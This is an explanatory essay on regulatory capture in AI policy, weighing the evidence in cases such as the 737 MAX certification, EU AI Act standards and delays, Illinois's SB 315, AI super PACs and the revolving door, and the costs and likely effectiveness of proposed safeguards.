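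To recognise capture, it helps to look for parts of a rule that burden a company's rivals without making anyone safer. One possible example is an exemption for products already on sale, like the one for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Carrigan and Coglianese note that such exemptions raise newcomers' relative costs. But an exemption may also have an innocent purpose, such as sparing customers from replacing a working system, so an investigator would still need to find out who asked for it and why.

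Silence from large companies is equally ambiguous evidence of capture. One economist noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a rule on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it, and concluded that they now valued it as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule might also have survived because the public supported it, or because American law is hard to change.

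### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated part of its certification work to employees of aircraft makers. Boeing employees acting for the FAA approved much of the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

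The first condition is easy to meet, since hardly anyone would defend a design in which one faulty sensor could bring down an airliner. The second is harder to meet. Delegation alone doesn't show a shift towards Boeing's interests, because Congress had authorised it and the FAA lacked the staff to do without it. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that ending delegation would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

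There is strong evidence of action by Boeing. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about MCAS. The group left MCAS out of its report, and airlines' manuals and training materials didn't mention it. Officials who don't know about a hazard are not favouring the company that hid it, so deception explains this decision better than capture in the usual sense. However, Carpenter and Moss's definition doesn't require the regulator to be a willing participant.

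A 2020 report by the House transportation committee gives better evidence of capture. It describes cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, including one about protecting the MAX's rudder cables. Because this happened repeatedly, it is reasonable to conclude that Boeing had weakly captured the FAA, though not certain, since managers can have good reasons to overrule engineers. These cases also don't show that capture caused the MAX crashes, because the rudder cables had nothing to do with them.

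### Interviews about influence on AI policy

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews, including one group interview, about American policy on general-purpose AI in January and February 2024. They asked experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups which channels of influence mattered most.

| Channel | How it works | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies shape which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
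| Advocacy | Companies lobby, hold private meetings and host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund or promote researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Companies choose what to reveal, withhold or present misleadingly | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to prestigious executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence journalists or what they publish | 7 |
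| Donations and gifts | Companies give money or other benefits to politicians | 4 |

Procedural obstruction, such as stalling a standards committee, and information overload, in which companies swamp officials with material, each came up in only one interview. Most of the experts worried that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. The experts therefore mostly feared corrosive capture rather than the kind Stigler described.

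Interviews are good for discovering channels of influence that leave no public record, such as private dinners where lobbyists stretch the limits on gifts, but they are much less suitable for ranking those channels. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, excluded anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models, and showed them a list of possible channels. Academic capture and media capture differ by only three interviews. The counts also measure how many experts thought a channel important, not how often it changed a policy.

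Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured, though many were concerned about the industry's influence. They named 14 goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in nearly every interview. The first condition for proving capture is hard to meet without more agreement on what the public interest is. The interviews are nearly three years old and predate the American state laws on frontier models, so they can't show how companies behave towards the officials who now enforce those laws.

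### Capture in a hundred news articles

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, then searched for them in 100 news articles. The mechanisms fall into five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence on knowledge and public debate. Of the articles, 25 came from a collection their own experts had made and 75 from Reuters coverage around the AI summits and EU negotiations of 2023–2025.

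They found 249 instances, with at least one in all but 11 articles. Influence on public debate and evasion of the law were the most common categories. Almost half the articles contained an argument used to justify such conduct, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or is needless red tape (15).

The counts depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' collection but 3% of the Reuters articles. The experts had chosen articles about regulation and industry influence, so their higher figure isn't surprising. The Reuters figure could be too low, because lobbying done in private may never reach the news.

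The counts also depend on judgement. Two researchers read each article independently. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped any instance they could not agree on. For example, one had classified a French AI company's partnership with a German defence start-up as economic coercion of the government, but they removed it because nobody had made an explicit threat. Discussion makes the final list more consistent, but another team might well have produced a different one.

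Many of the 249 instances would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. The list includes exaggerating what AI can do and breaking existing laws. A company that ignores a privacy law has broken a rule rather than changed it. Birhane and colleagues reply, in effect, that if companies repeatedly break the law and nobody stops them, their conduct becomes the rule in practice. That could be corrosive capture, but someone would have to show that the industry caused the lack of enforcement.

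Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. Neither study can show how often capture succeeds, because counting attempts can be misleading. Suppose companies try to weaken 90 rules in one country and succeed with 9, then try to weaken 30 in another and succeed with 27. The first country would probably have more news stories and more worried experts, although the industry weakened three times as many rules in the second.

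To measure how far companies succeed in influencing a set of rules, researchers would have to follow the rules from first draft to enforcement and decide in advance what the public interest required. They could then compare what happened to the clauses that companies opposed with what happened to the rest. This comparison could overstate companies' influence, because companies tend to oppose the strictest clauses, which legislators might have softened anyway.

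## Industry influence on AI laws and standards, and proposed safeguards

Some critics accuse AI companies of regulatory capture for getting rules weakened, delayed or left unenforced. Others accuse the leading laboratories of wanting strict rules because smaller competitors would find them harder to meet. Either could be capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires a clear account of the public interest, a shift in policy away from it, and industry action that plausibly caused the shift.

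### The two charges

The charge that companies weaken rules has four premises:

1. Rules that protected the public well would cost AI companies money or time.
2. Companies can influence the rules through lobbying, donations, expertise and jobs for officials.
3. They have used this influence to get weaker or later rules.
4. The public is worse off as a result.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two claims. To establish the third, critics must separate the companies' influence from everything else that pushed lawmakers in the same direction. The fourth depends on how good the original rule was, because a company that persuades lawmakers to drop a useless form weakens the law without harming anyone.

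The charge that laboratories use strict rules against their rivals also has four:

1. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so a small company pays about as much as a large one.
2. The rules would apply to small companies as well as to the leading laboratories.
3. The laboratories would gain more from weaker competition than they would spend on compliance.
4. The rules would not protect the public well enough to justify the harm to competition.

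The premise about who the law covers is the easiest to check, because it depends on written thresholds. Both charges can also be true of the same company, since it might support a federal law that start-ups struggle to meet and that displaces stricter state laws.

### Sacks's argument against Amodei's plan

On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws on risk assessment, outside testing and the pace of AI development. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" the same day. Sacks, a technology investor and former White House AI adviser, now co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he argued that the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs that sell a single family of models, but would not work for "the long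 tail of small custom models" that businesses use.

Sacks told Bloomberg in September that transparency and audit standards would be a good idea if the auditors had no ties to AI companies, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). He would rather discipline developers through product liability than through government approval (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Erick Erickson's column in The Patriot Post, *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), adds that an audit costs a start-up as much as a giant, while liability grows with the harm a product does. Erickson says that Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of the column. Liability does burden small competitors less, but it can't deter a harm much larger than the company's assets.

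The argument about fixed costs is correct, but its importance depends on the threshold. Suppose compliance costs $3 million a year, and a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for $2 an hour.

| Operations used in training | Cost of the training run | Compliance as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | $14 million | 22% |
| 10^26 | $140 million | 2% |
| 10^27 | $1.4 billion | 0.2% |

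David Sacks objected to a cut-off of 10^25 FLOPs, about a hundredth of what leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). At that level, compliance would be a serious expense for a small developer. Anthropic's earlier framework has the same cut-off, but its coverage also depends on a developer's revenue and research spending, which would exempt most small companies.

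The part about custom models is weaker, because B's short training run to adapt A's model uses far less computing than even the lower cut-off. The law would cover custom models like B's only if it also counted the computing used to train the original model. SB 53 doesn't, and a federal law could copy its wording.

### Exemptions and the toll on growing companies

Amodei had already answered the charge in August, saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*). Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or models below the frontier.

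Exempting more companies from a law makes it look less like an attack on competitors, but may leave more of the dangerous models uncovered. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and customise.

A start-up can also outgrow its exemption. OpenAI's blueprint promises to protect start-ups, but Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that audits and tests would still act as a "tollbooth" when a start-up tries to develop frontier AI. The blueprint doesn't specify where the threshold would be or who would pay.

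Suppose the duties begin at 500 million dollars of revenue and cost 3 million a year, and a company keeps 10 cents of each extra dollar as profit. A company just below the threshold would need about 30 million dollars of extra revenue to cover the cost, so it would earn more by staying there than by ending up between 500 and 530 million. The duties would therefore discourage some growth, but only among companies that expect to end up in that narrow range. A company that expects to reach a billion dollars would pay the cost and keep growing.

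Delay could burden start-ups much more than audit fees. A large laboratory that has to wait 90 days before a release loses some sales, but its older models continue to earn money. A start-up with one product and four months of cash might not survive the wait. Sacks's argument would be stronger if it focused on compulsory waiting periods instead of audit fees.

The cost of complying will also fall on more companies if the computing threshold never changes. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of companies could be smaller, since one developer can train many models, and the revenue test would still spare most start-ups from audits. Legislators could reduce the cost to companies further by phasing in the duties as a company's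 revenue grows or by paying for its first audit.

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei prefers to control the pace of frontier AI development with capability thresholds rather than limits on computing. A qualified agency could block a model that had reached a dangerous capability but lacked adequate safeguards. This wouldn't penalise a company merely for using a lot of computing. But a small developer can't know that its model is below the threshold without testing it, and testing has fixed costs too.

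### Does the plan favour Anthropic?

Two parts of Amodei's plan are the opposite of what Anthropic would ask for if it wanted easy legal protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes passages in which Amodei says that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that compliance should not protect companies from liability.

Anthropic could still benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race when Amodei first proposed slowing it down in September. Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on the form of the limit. Suppose a competitor is four months behind, and every developer must wait 90 days before using a model of a certain level to help build the next one. While the leader waits, the competitor comes within a month of that level, but once it gets there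 it must also wait 90 days, which puts it four months behind again. The rule preserves the lead but doesn't increase it. A shared limit on capability, which OpenAI's leaders proposed on the same day as Amodei's plan, would let the competitor catch up while the leader waited for permission to go further.

Sacks has a better case against the September essay's proposal that the government help competitors discuss a slowdown without breaking antitrust law. Sacks replied to Amodei that they wanted to "form a cartel", and competitors that agree to slow down are restricting what they supply, whatever their reasons. A public agency could avoid much of this problem by setting the pace itself and publishing its reasons, because the companies would not need to negotiate with each other.

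In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of capture. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the accusation is premature because Congress has not passed any of his plan, so policy has not shifted. Some critics also think the public interest requires much more than Amodei proposes. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. If Lifland is right, the danger is that Congress adopts a plan too weak to work, which is closer to the charge that companies weaken rules.

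### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The most detailed European rules will come from a joint committee of two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of this committee in early 2025 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies.

This shows that companies have an opportunity to influence the standards, but not that they have used it against the public. Engineers who build AI systems have knowledge the committee needs, and their employers can pay them to attend years of meetings, which few charities can afford. National standards bodies vote on the final text, and the Commission decides whether to list it in the Official Journal, so company staff don't have the final say.

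An investigator looking for capture would compare successive drafts of a standard. In the hiring example, a draft might require system providers to measure accuracy separately for women and men, while the final standard might ask only for "appropriate" measurements. If company members had pressed for this change and nobody had given a good technical reason for it, that would be fairly strong evidence of capture.

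Late standards helped to delay the high-risk rules, so a company that wanted a delay had a reason to prolong the committee's arguments. There is no good public evidence that any company did so, and disagreement over a new and difficult subject could have caused the same delay.

### The code of practice

The Commission asked independent experts to draft the code of practice for general-purpose models and invited about a thousand participants to comment. Model developers also got separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group with similar aims, criticised this as privileged access.

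Developers wanted fewer obligations, and some changes favoured them. An earlier draft required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that developers might consider. For people who apply for jobs through tools like B's, this looks like a shift away from the public interest.

But the drafters had another plausible reason for the change. Discrimination depends heavily on how a deployer uses a model, and the AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems such as hiring tools. The final code still directs developers to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further dangers.

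The code kept its requirement for external evaluators, though with exceptions, and Meta refused to sign. If companies had fully controlled the drafting, they would probably have produced a code they were all happy to sign. The record is evidence of, at most, weak capture of particular clauses. Minutes of the developers' workshops would help show whether the experts changed their minds because of what they heard there.

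### The Digital Omnibus

The evidence of industry influence is stronger for the Digital Omnibus. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the model developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission publicly refused, but in November it proposed the Omnibus, which would postpone the high-risk rules. Lawmakers eventually delayed the rules for hiring tools by 16 months. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated that digital companies were by then spending 151 million euros a year on lobbying the EU, about a third more than in 2023.

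Companies got two-thirds of the delay they asked for. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential report on Europe's economy, and Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, also called for a pause. Birhane and colleagues note that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, moved from calling for "simplification" to openly advocating deregulation in October 2025. Critics would need to show what caused her change of mind before counting it as a result of industry influence.

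The companies also wanted a pause in the rules for general-purpose models, but those rules began on time, in August 2025, a few weeks after the code of practice was ready. Lawmakers delayed the high-risk rules, for which the standards were missing. This pattern would fit if the missing standards mattered more than the lobbying. It would also fit if lobbying succeeded only where lawmakers had a respectable excuse for a delay.

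Whether the delay served the public interest is also disputed. Had the rules applied on time, a company of twenty people would have had to work out what the Act required without standards to guide it. But a hiring tool that goes on sale during the 16-month delay can benefit from the exemption for existing systems long after December 2027. Lawmakers could have delayed the rules and still required those tools to comply by a later date, as they did for systems used by public authorities. The lack of standards explains the delay better than it explains why lawmakers set no such date for those tools.

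### The negotiation of SB 315

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's SB 315 while legislators were still debating it. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that wants stronger regulation.

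| Change | How developers gain | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer qualifications for auditors and contents of audits | They know what to expect | Vague audits would be weak audits, which Secure AI had reason to oppose |
| Protection of proprietary information | Rivals learn less, but perhaps so do critics | Auditors will see secrets that thieves would want |
| Start moved from 2027 to 2028 | They avoid a year of audits | Qualified auditors are scarce |
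| No lawsuits by private citizens | They face one enforcer instead of many | California and New York have the same limit |
| Developers pay fees to cover the cost of the law | None | The state needs the money |

Schweikert does not report which party asked for each change, including the delay. Without the committee's correspondence, it would be unfair to attribute the whole list to Anthropic. The delay is the change most likely to harm the public, because a developer could have found an auditor in 2027 even if most of its competitors had struggled to find one.

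Industry also lost on the most important point, private audits. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Legislators kept the audits after the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, concluded that enough small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do them. The final law is stricter than those in California and New York. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, that is evidence against capture, although a stricter bill might have passed without the companies' involvement.

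OpenAI's endorsement makes more sense given its federal plans. Crowell quotes its view that the three state laws are creating "a de facto national framework", and in its blueprint OpenAI proposes that Congress adopt such a framework and then preempt the states. Supporting a state law can therefore be a step towards ending the state's power to pass a stricter one. But this would become regulatory capture only if Congress removed that power without providing equal protection.

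### Election money

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums provided it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with commitments of more than 100 million dollars. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It prefers a single national framework to separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and then ran in a 2026 Democratic primary for Congress.

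Anthropic gave 20 million dollars in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Groups with AI money spent on both sides of Bores's primary. The term "the industry" is misleading here because one company's president and a rival company were funding opposing campaigns.

The result of one primary is poor evidence of how much political spending influences AI legislation, because the spending can also deter other legislators. Suppose a group spends 10 million dollars against the sponsor of an AI bill and the sponsor wins, but 5 of 50 legislators who were planning similar bills drop them to avoid the same treatment. To detect this effect, researchers could compare how many AI bills legislators sponsor in places where such groups have threatened to spend and in similar places where they haven't.

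The RAISE Act is better evidence that companies weaken rules. Technology companies and investors opposed the bill, and the amended version cut its maximum penalties by 90%, making them less of a deterrent. But the new penalties also matched California's maximum for a first violation, and Governor Kathy Hochul may have wanted the two states' laws to agree. Industry pressure probably contributed to the cut, though it isn't possible to say how much.

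Supporting a politician does not guarantee control over their government. Politico found that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation agenda were calling his improvised restrictions worse than anything President Biden had proposed (Constantin, 2026, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*).

### When the regulator learns from the companies

Companies can influence regulation without spending anything on elections if officials depend on them for technical knowledge. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its evaluation methods with the developers it evaluates. The blueprint would also rely on developers' own measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

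Khan accepts that CAISI needs some help from industry, because the laboratories have much of the expertise. But whoever defines a benchmark decides which models count as dangerous, and Khan warns that a neutral law relying on "industry-authored benchmarks" is in effect an industry regime.

The limit on how many tokens an agent can use is one example of how this could happen. AISI's results suggest that a model can cross a danger threshold with a high limit but not with a low one. A developer could advise CAISI to use a low limit because it is cheaper and closer to ordinary use. Both reasons might be true, but the developer would avoid having to add extra safeguards to the model, even though the law had not changed.

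Khan proposes that CAISI publish its methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final decision for itself. If CAISI published everything, developers could train their models to pass its tests, so it should probably publish its token limits and scoring rules but keep the questions secret. Delay is a bigger problem, since validation could take months while developers release new models.

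Industry can also influence which harms are measured. OpenAI's blueprint defines safety in terms of catastrophic risks and leaves out discrimination, fraud and privacy. Khan calls this the document's most consequential framing choice. The choice is defensible because catastrophic risks could kill thousands of people, but it is also convenient for a company whose ordinary products raise the other problems every day.

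### People who change sides

An evaluator of frontier models needs staff who understand those models, and many of those staff will have worked for developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of CAISI's predecessor, joined Anthropic in 2025. Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI, founded the organisation from which METR grew, and headed safety at the same institute as Kelly before joining the board of OpenAI's foundation. Rishi Sunak, who founded Britain's AI Safety Institute (now AISI) as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025.

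These moves don't show that anyone made a biased decision, but an official might go easy on a company that could later offer a job, and a former official might use old friendships to win favours. A cooling-off period, during which officials may not take certain jobs or lobby their former colleagues, helps with both problems. Britain's advisory committee on such appointments told Sunak not to lobby the government for two years after leaving office, but it had no power to punish a breach.

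Evidence from other fields on government staff who move to private jobs is mixed. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) found that American lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost about a quarter of their revenue when that senator left office. Their clients had evidently been paying for a connection as well as expertise. But deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private firms had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because toughness showed their skill. Some lawyers based in Washington were an exception. A ban on lobbying former colleagues therefore has better support than a ban on working for industry at all.

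Long bans would also make recruitment harder. Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint proposes fast hiring and temporary tours of duty at CAISI, but no cooling-off periods or rules about withdrawing from particular decisions. The government could pay former staff during their cooling-off period. If 20 specialists left CAISI each year and each received $200,000 for a year, this would cost $4 million, or 4% of the roughly $100 million a year that Khan says the draft Great American AI Act implies for CAISI. But $200,000 wouldn't make up for a $1 million salary at an AI laboratory, so some good candidates would still refuse the job.

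### What each safeguard costs

| Route of influence | Safeguard | Main cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies shape standards in private | Public comment on changes, with written reasons | Months of delay | Weak, since business comments tend to have more effect |
| The regulator cannot afford experts | Fees levied on developers | The regulator may depend on those who pay | Good for speed, less clear for safety |
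| Developers choose and pay their assessors | Assessment by government staff | Scarce staff, and a risk of political interference | Indirect, from pollution audits in Gujarat |
| Developers decide what officials may read | Unredacted filings with the regulator | Leaks of secrets | One telling case at Anthropic |
| Officials want jobs in industry | Cooling-off periods | Fewer applicants | Mixed |
| Only companies can afford to take part | Funded public-interest seats | Slower decisions, and disputes over who sits in them | Suggestive, from coal mines |

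Public comment periods make private influence visible, which helps investigators, but they don't give people without lawyers an equal voice. Khan argues that a body able to revise binding requirements needs public comment, because officials who can change standards at will are continuously open to influence from the most technically capable party. Developers also benefit, because they get warning of changes. However, Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied comments on 40 American federal rules and found that agencies tended to move towards what businesses wanted, especially when businesses dominated the comments.

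Fees would give a regulator money that doesn't depend on yearly budget fights. If five developers split CAISI's $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million, or about 0.03% of the $65 billion in annual revenue that Kahn says Anthropic was heading for in August. Fees in proportion to revenue, like those in Illinois, would also avoid the fixed costs that worry Sacks.

American drug regulation shows both the benefit and the danger of funding a regulator with industry fees. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hire more reviewers, and reviews have become much faster. In return, the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, although the FDA disputed some of their data. The fees may be harmless if legislators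 set them and the payers can't negotiate what they get in return.

That experience points to a risk in OpenAI's blueprint, which would let a developer release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan notes that the requirement would then be weakest when CAISI was busiest. A developer could also benefit by keeping CAISI underfunded. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead, which would delay developers somewhat but remove that incentive.

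Khan also questions why private assessors should examine frontier models at all. Governments usually rely on certified private assessors when they have too many products to check, but there are only about five frontier laboratories. Government staff would not depend on the developer for fees, and they could use classified information. This argument may soon weaken as the number of models grows. If the projections Crowell cites are right, developers will add about 57 models a year above 10^26 operations between 2027 and 2030. If each needed ten specialists for a month, CAISI would need nearly 50 people for this work alone, and very few people have the necessary skills.

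The Gujarat experiment supports stopping companies from choosing and paying their own auditors, but the auditors there were still private. Government assessors might have other biases, such as a wish to please an administration that favours or dislikes a particular developer. A government could reduce this danger by requiring assessors to publish their findings even when officials reject them.

An easier safeguard is Khan's proposal to give the regulator a confidential, unredacted version of each safety report and have someone other than the developer rule on disputed redactions. The withheld examples that lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring show why full access matters. The regulator would need secure systems and an exemption from public-records requests, because spies would want a file of every developer's weaknesses.

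### A third party at the table

Another approach is to keep companies at a distance from regulators. Birhane and colleagues point to campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries, which call for binding rules on how officials and companies deal with each other and for separation between public and private interests. A rule that officials publish their diaries and the minutes of their meetings with companies would be easy to introduce. Full separation would work less well for AI than for tobacco, because nobody can test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation, whereas health officials can measure deaths from smoking without help from cigarette companies.

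In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue that regulators and companies can often solve problems more cheaply by cooperating than by fighting in court, but that close cooperation also makes capture more likely. Their remedy, tripartism, adds a public-interest group as a third party with the right to see the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations, and sue or prosecute under the same conditions as the regulator.

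A company would then have to win over two bodies instead of one. If it had a 30% chance of capturing each independently, its chance of capturing both would be 9%. But if the same donors or former employees of the same laboratory influenced both bodies, the two chances would not be independent, and the combined chance could be close to 30%. Sacks makes a similar complaint about METR, which he calls "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", although METR takes no money from frontier developers.

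Ayres and Braithwaite would therefore let other groups compete for the position, so that they could replace a group that had become too friendly with the industry. Someone would still have to choose between the competitors. Legislators could divide the seats between, for example, a trade union, a disability organisation and a group of security researchers. A union might notice that a hiring standard ignored career breaks, while the security researchers would be more useful on the theft of model weights.

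For groups that represent consumers and workers, funding matters as much as the right to attend standards meetings. The EU already pays such groups to help write standards, including those for AI. They can comment and propose changes, but they can't vote on the final standard and have no right to enforce it. They therefore have only about half the rights that tripartism calls for, and companies still have far more people in the meetings.

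The best evidence that third parties help comes from places where they have real powers. American miners' representatives have a legal right to accompany government inspectors. Morantz (2013) found that unionised underground coal mines had fewer serious injuries and deaths between 1993 and 2010 than non-union mines. The study can't separate the effect of joining inspections from the other things unions do. Miners can also see a cracked roof more easily than a job applicant can see a fault in an AI scoring tool.

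Tripartism also has drawbacks. A group might leak a developer's secrets, or block a sensible compromise because its supporters prefer a fight. Legislators could let only cleared specialists appointed by the group see the most dangerous material, and require the group to get a court's permission before suing. Too many such limits would leave the group with a place in the process but little power.
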